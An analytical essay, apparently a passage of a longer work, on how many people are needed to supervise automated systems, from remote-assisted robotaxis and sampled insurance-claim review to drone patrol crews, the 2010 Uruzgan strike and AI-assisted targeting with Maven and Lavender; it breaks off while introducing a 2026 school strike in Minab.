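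Sharing operators among vehicles saves less labor when the operators do the driving. An operator who is steering one truck remotely cannot help a second truck until the first one stops. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 0.6 operators per vehicle kept delays close to zero, with 40 percent less labor than one operator per vehicle. Below that ratio, losses rose steeply.

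The savings disappear when one event makes every vehicle request help at once. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modeled a service in which requests arrive in batches. When it is unclear what a car should do, it sends simulations of many possible futures to a crowd of remote workers for advice. As requests become more frequent, the number of workers needed grows less than proportionally. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles as those around Minneapolis, but in the model they need only about 1.8 times as many workers. Doubling the size of each batch, however, exactly doubles the staff needed. Daw and colleagues warn that a manager who treats batches as a higher rate of requests will always hire too few people.

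The same mathematics applies when the batch of requests comes from a thousand cars at dark traffic lights. A blackout in San Francisco caused a surge of requests from Waymo's robotaxis. Goodall's 2020 paper includes an emergency scenario in which a million extra vehicles take to the road during the busiest hour, and the average wait for an operator is only eight seconds, even at night. But each vehicle still requests help at the usual rate of once in 397 hours, so the scenario tests the effect of more vehicles on the road, not of a single event that makes many of them need help at once.

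Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers the harder case, in which a government closes a city's roads to automated cars, for example by altering their digital maps. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment. If all of them needed a remote driver, they would outnumber the 19,072 operators nationwide by almost eight to one. Because the operators work in shifts, fewer than 6,000 would be on duty. Even if each car needed only five minutes of an operator's time and no cars elsewhere needed help, getting to all of them would take about two hours.

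Hiring enough staff to handle such events is expensive, because nearly all of the extra people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It is usually cheaper to make waiting safe, for instance by programming cars to pull over out of the way. This reduces the harm from a long queue, but it does not help a passenger who needs to leave the area, and it depends on the car detecting that it should stop.

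### Fewer but harder requests

Better automation reduces the number of requests, but it is likely to eliminate the easy ones first. Suppose the 400 hourly requests in the invented fleet consist of 360 easy ones that take 30 seconds each and 40 hard ones that take five and a half minutes each. Removing every easy request would cut the number of requests by 90 percent but the work by only 45 percent, from 400 minutes to 220. A company that reduced its staff in proportion to the number of requests would have one agent left to do work that keeps nearly four people busy.

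In Goodall's estimates, the number of people needed depends heavily on how long each request takes. Between 2017 and 2018, the average time between disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode, rose from 44 to 397 hours for Waymo's cars in California. If every request takes five minutes, this improvement reduces the estimated national workforce from 166,328 to 19,072. If the average request instead grew from one minute to ten over the same period, the workforce would rise slightly, from 34,126 to 37,538. There is no evidence that requests grew that much, and some improvements also make hard problems easier to solve. But a falling intervention rate does not by itself show that the need for people is falling as quickly.

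The agents also lose the routine requests that kept them in practice. This is the irony of automation that Bainbridge described, here in a control room that serves hundreds of machines.

### Errors that no system reports

All the queue calculations assume that a system can detect when it needs help. Goodall points out that disengagement records are a poor guide to this, because test drivers started some of the disengagements themselves, and in those cases the car might not have requested help. The Uber car in Tempe gave its alert too late for anyone to act, so having more remote assistants waiting for requests would not have helped.

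Finding unreported errors requires people to examine output that looks normal. Better software can reduce the number of requests people have to answer, but it does not reduce the work of checking, which grows with total output or with the part of it that a company decides to check. If better software lowers the error rate from one case in 100 to one in 10,000, a reviewer has to read an average of 10,000 cases to find each error, up from 100.

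In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses software to decide claims. Its 25 reviewers each check 80 randomly chosen claims a day, at six minutes per claim, for a total of 2,000 a day. They recognize every error they see. One percent of the software's decisions are wrong, and it reports none of them.

| Claims per day | Share checked | Wrong decisions | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
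| 100,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 |

The reviewers find 20 errors a day at every level of output. To check 20 percent of a million claims, the insurer would need 2,500 reviewers, or its 25 reviewers could spend only 3.6 seconds on each claim they checked. More accurate software only partly makes up for this. If output grows from 10,000 to 100,000 claims while the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, customers still receive 100 wrong decisions a day, but the reviewers find two of them instead of 20.

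Random sampling is much better at measuring quality than at correcting individual mistakes. If reviewers find 20 errors in a random sample of 2,000 claims, the true error rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. This range is nearly the same whether the sample comes from 100,000 claims or a million, because it depends mainly on how many claims reviewers check, not on what share of the total they check. A small team can therefore monitor the average quality of a very large output. It can also quickly detect a fault that affects many cases. If a software update spoils one claim in 100, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one spoiled claim 95 percent of the time. Simultaneous failures overwhelm a queue of requests, but they are among the easiest to detect by sampling.

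Checking a sample does not directly help customers whose claims were not checked. It may lead the insurer to fix the software or reopen old decisions, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible. A sample can also miss rare errors. If 2,000 sampled claims contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent, or 1,500 wrong decisions a day out of a million. An error that occurs once in a million claims would appear in the sample about once every 500 days. Reviewers also miss some errors in the claims they check, particularly since people tend to overlook things they seldom see. If they miss half, the measured error rate will be half the true rate, and a larger sample will not correct this. The insurer can estimate how much reviewers miss by adding some claims with known errors.

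Risk-based sampling sends reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. If software selected 2,000 of the 100,000 claims for review, and those 2,000 contained 300 of the 1,000 errors, the same reviewers would find 300 errors instead of 20. Olsen and Goodrich discuss the same choice for a guard with many security cameras. Showing each camera in turn gives each equal time, but a fast intruder will probably get past. Showing the camera with the most movement works better, except in a windstorm, when the guard would see mostly waving trees.

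A risk score can also miss the errors that matter most. If the software that ranks the claims tends to make the same mistakes as the software that decides them, confident mistakes will get low scores and no reviewer will see them. The insurer also can't calculate its overall error rate from claims chosen for looking suspicious. It can reduce both problems by reserving some checks for randomly selected claims. Suppose it uses 1,500 of the 2,000 daily checks on the riskiest claims, and these contain 250 errors. The other 98,500 claims then contain 750 errors. The remaining 500 checks, chosen at random from those claims, would find about four errors a day, enough to show within a few weeks roughly how many errors the risk score misses.

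## Drone crews and the analysts behind them

A surveillance drone collects video all day, and somebody has to watch it. The US Air Force counts the people involved in each combat air patrol, or orbit, which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. This takes several aircraft, because a replacement has to arrive before the first one runs low on fuel. A small crew near the theater handles takeoff and landing. In between, a pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the cameras, control the aircraft by satellite link, often from a base in the United States. Mechanics maintain the aircraft and the ground stations. Analysts at other bases study the video and report what they see.

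### Staff per patrol

Around 2010, the Air Force needed about 170 people for each patrol by a Predator or Reaper, its two armed drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by a Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, took about 260 people, including about 160 imagery analysts. The Air Force spokesman who supplied the figures warned against comparing the two, because the Global Hawk gathers far more information.

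The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, apparently from July 2015, breaks down the staffing by role for a 24-hour patrol with four aircraft. It doesn't name a source for its numbers. Its labels appear to group the staff as follows.

| | Launch and recovery | Mission control | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4 | 10 | |
| Sensor operators | 4 | 10 | |
| Mission coordinators | | 10 | |
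| Video crew | | | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | | | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | | | 16 |
| Maintenance | 55 | 8 | 14 |
| Leadership | | 16 | 23 |
| **Total** | **63** | **54** | **95** |

The total is 212 people, of whom only 28 are pilots or sensor operators. Keeping one seat filled usually takes about five people, so the 30 people in the video crew could keep six seats filled. Mission control has ten pilots, about twice as many as one seat requires, possibly because pilots also need time for briefings, training and rest.

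Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, gives a lower number in War on the Rocks' *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*. He writes that by the 2010s a Reaper orbit could involve as many as 150 people, and that automated analysis has since reduced this number. The estimates probably differ in whom they include. Without its 39 leaders, for example, the graphic's total would be 173, close to the Air Force's 170.

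These numbers are not for single aircraft; 212 people for four aircraft is 53 per aircraft. A comparison with crewed aircraft also has to adjust for hours flown, because a patrol provides 168 hours of coverage a week. If a crewed surveillance plane has a staff of 60 and flies 30 hours a week, it needs two people per weekly hour of coverage. A drone patrol's staff of 170 is nearly three times as large, but the patrol needs only about one person per weekly hour. Watching the same area without a break would take 336 people with crewed planes of this kind. The comparison must also count analysts for both aircraft, because counting the people who study a drone's video but not those who study a crewed plane's photographs overstates the drone's staffing relative to the plane's.

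*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that after adjustment, drones had lower personnel and operating costs than crewed surveillance aircraft, both per aircraft and per flying hour. Total staffing did not fall, however, because commanders wanted so much more surveillance.

### The autonomy paradox

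*The autonomy paradox*, by Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), argued that systems designed to reduce the need for human operators require more people to support them. Its leading example was unmanned aircraft, which carry no crew but need shifts of operators, maintainers and analysts on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Tom Clancy, chief technology officer of the drone manufacturer Aurora Flight Sciences, said in 2016 that unmanned systems take more people to operate than manned ones.

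Blackhurst and colleagues gave no staffing figures, but the 2015 breakdown allows a rough test of what causes the high numbers. Remote flight accounts for only a small share of the staff. It requires a separate crew of eight pilots and sensor operators near the runway, because the video reaches the United States two to five seconds late, too late for a safe landing. Adding the eight people who maintain the distant control station gives 16, or about 8 percent of the total. Remote flight also saves some staff, since nobody has to stand by to rescue a pilot who has been shot down.

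Persistence matters much more. If the patrol flew 40 hours a week instead of 168, each seat would need slightly more than one employee instead of nearly five. If every job shrank in the same proportion, the total staff would fall from 212 to 50. This overstates the saving, because the patrol would still need some leaders and mechanics, but persistence could account for up to three quarters of the staff.

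The volume of video and other intelligence accounts for the 95 people in analysis, or 45 percent. In the Global Hawk figures, imagery analysts alone make up about 60 percent. These shares overlap with the share for persistence, because the video creates the need for each analyst's seat and filling that seat 24 hours a day takes five people.

Watling's history of the Predator and Reaper fits this result. At first the aircraft seemed to save labor, because three or four crews of two could provide coverage that would otherwise take many more flights. Then the military realized that the aircraft could gather radio signals, as well as imagery of a much wider area than the crew was watching, and it hired analysts to interpret both. Warships have a similar history. A modern American destroyer needs only six sailors to operate its five-inch gun, but its total crew is about as large as that of a Second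 World War destroyer, according to the Atlantic Council. The Navy moved the sailors it no longer needed for older tasks to new missions such as missile defense.

The paradox therefore accurately describes what happened to total staffing, but autonomy is a poor explanation for it. Pilots flew Predators and Reapers remotely, so the aircraft were hardly autonomous. The staff grew because each hour of surveillance became cheaper and commanders asked for more hours and more analysis. Blackhurst and colleagues partly recognized this. They criticized the habit of adding sensors and video streams, and wrote that the aim should be to find a target with the fewest resources, not to see everything. If they are right, further automating the flying would do little to help the analysts and could give them more to watch.

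### One pilot for several aircraft

The Air Force has tried to reduce the number of pilots its drones need. By 2008 it had equipment that let one pilot control more than one Predator at a time, but pilots could rarely handle more than two, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2008). That article cites no source and describes no tests, so it is weak evidence of how many drones one pilot could control.

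In November 2015 The World reported a proposal by Lt. Gen. Robert Otto, the Air Force's top intelligence officer, to cut the crew from two people to one. Otto said one person could manage both the aircraft and the sensors on some missions if the cockpit were redesigned, but the proposal came without test results. The two programs needed about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators at the time, so the plan could have cut hundreds of positions. Richard Whittle, who wrote a history of the Predator, thought it might work, but noted that even Otto expected some missions to need two people, perhaps including those that dropped bombs.

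Neither idea would cut a patrol's total staff by much. If each remote pilot flew two patrols instead of one, the 2015 staffing would fall by five people per patrol, or 2 percent. Removing the sensor operators from mission control would cut ten people, or 5 percent. It would also leave the pilot without a colleague watching the same video, much as Uber left its test drivers alone when it took the second operator out of the cars.

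But the Air Force had the most trouble filling these jobs. In 2008 it was borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft for nearly three years at a time, and this rotation contributed to a shortage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* that since fiscal year 2016 the Air Force had had fewer drone pilots and sensor operators than it had authorized. A policy approved in January 2017 was supposed to give units regular time away from combat operations by 2024, but the Air Force had no overall measure of whether it was hiring and keeping enough people to do this.

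The Air Force was also short of instructors to train crews. It had calculated how many it needed based on a course of 49 training days, although the course had grown to 83. It couldn't fill even this understated number of positions, and for a time it shortened the training. In May 2024, officials told GAO that the Air Force had enough drone personnel, because so many were staying, and enough instructors.

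### The Uruzgan strike

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan after a Predator drone had followed them for hours. The passengers were all civilians, including students, shopkeepers, families and men looking for work in Iran. Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale investigated the attack for the Army. His team's interviews and a transcript of the drone crew's conversations show in unusual detail how information moved between the people watching. The geographer Derek Gregory draws on both sources in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, as does Cockburn in *Kill Chain*, a 2015 book about drone warfare.

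A US Special Forces team and Afghan soldiers landed near the village of Khod shortly after midnight. Someone then called over an open radio for fighters to gather and defend the village. When vehicles appeared in the dark and flashed their lights at each other, the Americans suspected they were Taliban reinforcements. The people tracking the vehicles had different information and different ways of passing it on.

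| Who | What they had | Whom they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Video analysts in Florida | Drone video and digital maps | The drone crew and the Kandahar headquarters, by text chat |
| Drone crew in Nevada | Drone video, chat and radio | The air controller at Khod, by radio |
| Ground commander and air controller at Khod | Radio reports and intercepted Taliban messages | The drone crew and other aircraft by radio, and Kandahar by satellite link |
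| Special Forces headquarters at Kandahar | Drone video, chat and maps | The ground commander, usually by asking the drone crew to have him switch on his satellite phone |
| Helicopter crews | Radio reports, and later their own view | The air controller, by radio |

The analysts could not speak to the troops or hear what the drone crew told them. One analyst told McHale that they could only hope the crew was providing the best information possible. The ground commander, who couldn't see the vehicles, had the authority to order a strike.

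At 5:36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The sensor operator did not believe them and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to identify children but not rifles. He then told the air controller that there were "two possible children." The analysts' messages did not include the word "possible," according to an intelligence sergeant who later read them to the investigators. The pilot explained that his crew called something possible when it was unsure about an analyst's report. At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, he reported a potential use of human shields without consulting the analysts.

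About two hours later, he passed on a new count of 21 "military-age males," no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator guessed they were about 12, and the pilot said early teens, again without asking Florida. The analysts agreed, but then changed their report to a single adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Boys aged three and four were among those later killed.

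The vehicles' direction caused a similar disagreement. Shortly before 7 a.m. two fighter jets flew over, and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The pilot told the air controller that his crew could not tell whether the vehicles were leaving or trying to get around the troops' flank. At 7:10 the chief analyst wrote that they seemed to be evading the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The drone crew's mission coordinator replied that the jets had scared the convoy. Nobody passed the analyst's assessment on to the air controller. The pilot later defended assuming a flanking move as the "most conservative call," meaning the safest assumption for the soldiers on the ground. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, understood a conservative call to be one that avoids firing.

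The headquarters at Kandahar had the same video on a large screen. The officer in charge overnight usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. He had been in the job for three weeks with little training and didn't wake his superiors. His log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36. His replacement arrived at 7:35, noticed the vehicles were moving away from the troops, and fetched a military lawyer. The lawyer asked for the distance, about 13 kilometers, and advised that nothing in the video showed a hostile act or hostile intent. The headquarters decided to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them.

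Meanwhile, a more senior commander at Bagram had called Kandahar to press for a strike. According to Geographical Imaginations (2015), he insisted that the vehicles were heading toward Khod, but investigators pointed out that they had been moving away. He had never consulted a map and had missed an icon in the corner of the video that showed the direction of travel.

The ground commander did not know about the plan to stop the vehicles. He had intercepted messages about fighters joining forces, he had heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, and there was shooting to the south. He concluded that the Taliban were surrounding him. He said he told Kandahar of his decision to strike between 8:20 and 8:30, but the records that investigators received stopped at 6:50. The officer on duty at Kandahar said he would have stopped the attack if he had known.

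The helicopters fired at about 8:45. Their crews had heard of 21 men and at least three weapons, but not of any children. They stopped firing when they saw women waving brightly colored scarves. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

### Findings and objections

McHale blamed the drone crew most severely. He found that the crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and he called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He praised the ground commander for waiting several hours, but found that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale also criticized two command posts for failing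 to analyze the situation and taking 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties. Gen. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. As an Army officer, McHale could not recommend discipline for an Air Force crew.

The drone crew's squadron commander disagreed with this verdict. An investigator told him that the transcript contained 13 passages in which the crew modified the analysts' assessments. The commander answered that the crew had argued only among themselves, that the pilot's radio reports remained neutral, and that the air controller had been eager for a strike from the start. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory sees merit in both views, because other people had already decided that the convoy was a threat when the crew joined in, but the crew did not challenge that impression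 and made it stronger. According to Cockburn, the Air Force's own investigation found that the crew had perhaps "clouded the picture on adolescents," and placed much of the blame on the special operations command.

The defense that the radio reports were neutral is hard to accept in full. The word "possible" and the claim about human shields went out over the radio, but the analysts' judgment that the vehicles were leaving did not. The analysts also made mistakes. They counted no women, although there were several, and the chief analyst told McHale that she had been trained to treat washing and praying as a sign of an attack. If the ground commander had heard everything the analysts wrote, he would have been better warned about the children and the direction of travel, but he would also have heard some of the same mistakes.

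The terminology also made errors more likely. McHale recommended banning "military-age male" because it implied that all adult men were combatants, and McChrystal agreed. Blackhurst and colleagues use "scenario fulfillment" to describe a crew unconsciously changing information to match the pattern it expects. They apply the phrase to the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but it fits the Uruzgan transcript at least as well. When the drone crew there saw no rifles, it supposed that the men had left them in the vehicles.

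### More people and more control

Many people were watching the convoy. During the night the Florida team doubled the number of people in every position because it wanted more of them watching the vehicles. This may have helped the team count passengers, but the additional analysts saw the same narrow view. Most of the time the camera could show only two of the three vehicles at once, and zooming out made the image too coarse to be useful.

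More watchers increase the chance that somebody notices a problem, provided they don't all make the same mistake. If six people each have an independent 30 percent chance of overlooking a child, the chance that all six do so is less than 0.1 percent. If the child is too blurred to recognize, adding people hardly helps. A warning must also reach the person who decides. At Uruzgan, an observation could pass from a video analyst to the chief analyst, the mission coordinator, the pilot, the air controller and then the ground commander. If each of the five handovers preserved a warning 90 percent of the time, it would arrive intact only 59 percent of the time.

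Different people held different parts of real control. The analysts had the best view and some time to think, but the power over the strike belonged to the ground commander, who relied on other people's descriptions. The lawyer recognized that an attack had no legal basis, and the headquarters acted on his advice, but its plan didn't reach the ground commander before he gave the order. A direct line from Florida to Khod might have prevented the strike with almost no extra staff.

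A direct line is not always enough, though. In September 2009 the American pilots of two crewed fighter jets saw crowds around two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. They proposed flying low to scatter the people before any attack. The German commander on the ground heard this and ordered them to bomb anyway. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140.

The military had not solved the problem by the end of the war. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The target, an aid worker's car, had been under surveillance for eight hours. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports that the Air Force's inspector general interviewed 22 people directly involved. The inspector general attributed the strike to confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, The Intercept (2021) reported.

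These cases, like most accident reports, show that a large staff can fail to maintain control, but not how often it succeeds. Geographical Imaginations cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 which found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that longer observation by more people makes strikes safer. However, drones and conventional aircraft may have attacked different kinds of targets, so the difference may not come from how people supervised the strikes.

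### Small drones since 2022

The war in Ukraine has made small, cheap drones far more common than Predators ever were. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and a government plan to produce a million in 2024. At such rates, a figure for staff per drone is useful only if readers know which drones it includes. A team that flies one drone at a time and loses one a day uses about 30 a month, so its staff per drone is about 30 times higher if only the drone in the air is counted than if all the drones used that month are.

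Watling's article describes one such team, a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit he traveled with in June 2022. The unit wanted to fly an autonomous camera drone over Russian positions. Eight people drove into no-man's-land, set up communications equipment and stayed for several hours. They included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and others to protect them. Elsewhere, electronic warfare staff helped plan the route and image analysts studied the pictures. This was a single mission early in the war, so it doesn't establish a typical crew size for Ukraine in 2026. But the team was large because of enemy fire, which better autopilots do not remove.

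Watling expects automation to move soldiers to other jobs without reducing their number. A squad with a robot machine gun still needs people to storm a trench or guard prisoners, and somebody has to free the robot when it gets stuck in soft ground. He thinks an army that concentrates its robots could need somewhat fewer people. Two people could oversee the firing of a platoon's antitank missiles, for example, although more would have to keep watch and do the maintenance. These are an experienced observer's judgments rather than trial results.

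Ferguson's argument is more general. He writes that Western governments have come to believe that machines can make up for smaller armies. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst forecast that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, but in 2024 it still had 1.28 million people on active duty. Ferguson argues that in a war for national survival between technologically equal opponents, both sides escalate until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. This argument from history concerns the size of armies more than the number of people each machine needs, so it would not rule out one person directing many drones. He also doubts that keeping humans "in the loop" makes war ethical, because people have made many of war's worst decisions after careful thought.

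The Air Force has wanted each pilot to control more aircraft for years. Col. Brandon Baker, its director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should be in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft, with a human still deciding on airstrikes. Few results from real operations have been published. The most specific is still the 2008 report that pilots could rarely handle more than two Predators, which needed much more attention than an aircraft that flies itself. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, people supervised four highly automated aircraft but often failed to notice when one needed help.

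Recent figures describe how much data the equipment can take in, not how much a person can supervise. An officer in the 82nd Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that on a deployment to the US Central Command area, one field computer could process up to 20 sensor feeds at once. Across a brigade, soldiers could face hundreds of feeds and even more objects detected by the software. The specialist's work shifts from flying to checking detections, finding false alarms and resolving contradictions. As a hypothetical example, if 200 feeds each produced one detection a minute worth checking, and each check took ten seconds, the checks would keep 33 people busy, without counting anyone flying the drones.

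## Analysts who approve targets suggested by AI

Software can also take over part of the analysts' work by finding possible targets, which a smaller number of people then approve. Their approval is then the main safeguard, and its value depends on what they can find out before approving a target.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the main American example. It collects data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the steps that follow. Computer vision algorithms highlight images for intelligence analysts to review. People then confirm what each object is and where, exclude targets they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The software carries each request up the chain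 of command, where somebody approves or rejects it. After a strike, analysts examine the damage.

Much of the labor Maven saves is clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to do the work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand, KTVZ reported. In 2024, Maven was less accurate than human analysts at identifying objects, at about 60 percent against 84 percent, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has changed since then, and by 2026 it included Anthropic's language model Claude, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

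### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq war cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

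The comparison measures efficiency in exercises, which ranged from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco gives no error rates for either cell, so the result doesn't show whether 20 people recognize a civilian building as reliably as 2,000. A practice range also has no civilians living on it and no enemy trying to hide.

The two numbers may not count the same things either. If the 20 people filled 20 seats during an exercise, staffing those seats around the clock would take about 100 people, and the reduction would be twentyfold instead of hundredfold. The 20 also exclude the staff of at least 21 companies that helped develop the software. A smaller cell does not mean that fewer people work on targeting overall. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven across all its uses, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

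Army leaders told CSET's researchers that they hoped to go much further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. The exercises had not reached that rate.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of people approving targets at speed is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, by comparing them with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

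In earlier wars, officers built the case against each human target by hand. They confirmed that he was a senior commander, found his address and established when he was home. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli army decided to target Hamas members of any rank, and it did not have enough staff to do this for tens of thousands of people.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why it had marked somebody. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. For junior militants, he checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell by voice. The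 army assumed that a marked woman was a mistake, because the groups' military wings have no women. Officers still had to consider expected civilian deaths before a strike, but the sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, the system had marked 3,700 people by mistake. The true figure could be higher, because the error rate depends on the threshold. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the system marked police officers and civil defense workers under a broader definition of a Hamas operative. Checking the sample could not establish how accurate Lavender was under looser settings. It also did not help people outside the sample whom the system had marked by mistake.

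Checking a target's sex would catch few of these mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and that 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 80 errors among 980 targets, or about 8 percent instead of 10. According to B., most errors came from a militant giving his phone to his son, older brother or another man. The check would miss all of these.

The Israeli military denies this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It also says that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions,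 and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every strike.

The statement and the officers' accounts may differ partly because the statement mostly describes what directives require, while the officers described what they did. The denial that any predictive system exists is harder to reconcile with footage, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI center described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants.

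The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, about when the others said the army gave its general approval. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

### Time per target

If *n* people share *r* approvals an hour, and each target needs one person, the time for each target is

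3,600 × *n* ÷ *r* seconds.

According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, one targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. The table compares these rates with the Army's goal and B.'s description.

| Pace | Targets per person per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| One officer without Maven | 30 | 2 minutes |
| The Army's goal of 1,000 an hour, shared by 20 people | 50 | 72 seconds |
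| One officer with Maven | 80 | 45 seconds |
| Lavender check | 180 | 20 seconds |

The 20 people would have 72 seconds per target only if all of them did nothing but decide on targets. If 15 of them handled imagery, weapons and communications, the other five would have 18 seconds per target.

A shortage of staff does not seem to explain why checks in Gaza took only 20 seconds. The army could have examined its targets more carefully if it had been willing to bomb more slowly. If "dozens" meant 60 targets a day, B. spent 20 minutes a day on checks. In an eight-hour shift, B. could have spent eight minutes on each target, though B. may have had other duties. A hundred analysts could have checked all 37,000 names, at an hour each, in about 46 eight-hour days.

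The war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows why the overall pace of strikes is not enough to judge how well targets were reviewed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Just Security reported that the first day's total was ten times what the US military could process before Maven. A single officer approving all 1,000 would have had 86 seconds for each, but 20 officers splitting the work would have had 29 minutes. Planners had also selected many of the targets before the war, when they had more time. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

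### What a reviewer can still control

A fast pace weakens the power to intervene less than it weakens the other conditions for real control. Even at 20 seconds per target, B. could refuse one, but he knew hardly anything that could justify refusing. A person can recognize a man's voice in that time, but cannot find out who owns the phone or why the software marked him. With one or two minutes, a reviewer could probably compare a location with a map or notice that a satellite image is old. Requesting a new image, or finding the analyst who knows the area, takes longer.

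Reviewers also become less attentive and face pressure to approve targets. A reviewer who has seen the software be right nine times out of ten has good reason to expect it to be right again, and the experiments on complacency suggest that this expectation leads to less careful checking. B. said his superiors shouted at the officers for more targets. He also defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry about human judgment in those weeks is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone was supervising the software, and B. himself said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

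American officials have promised that people will keep making the decisions. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, Newswav reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions," according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). Neither statement sets a minimum review time or specifies what the person must examine, so a 20-second check of a voice would satisfy both. Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

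### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

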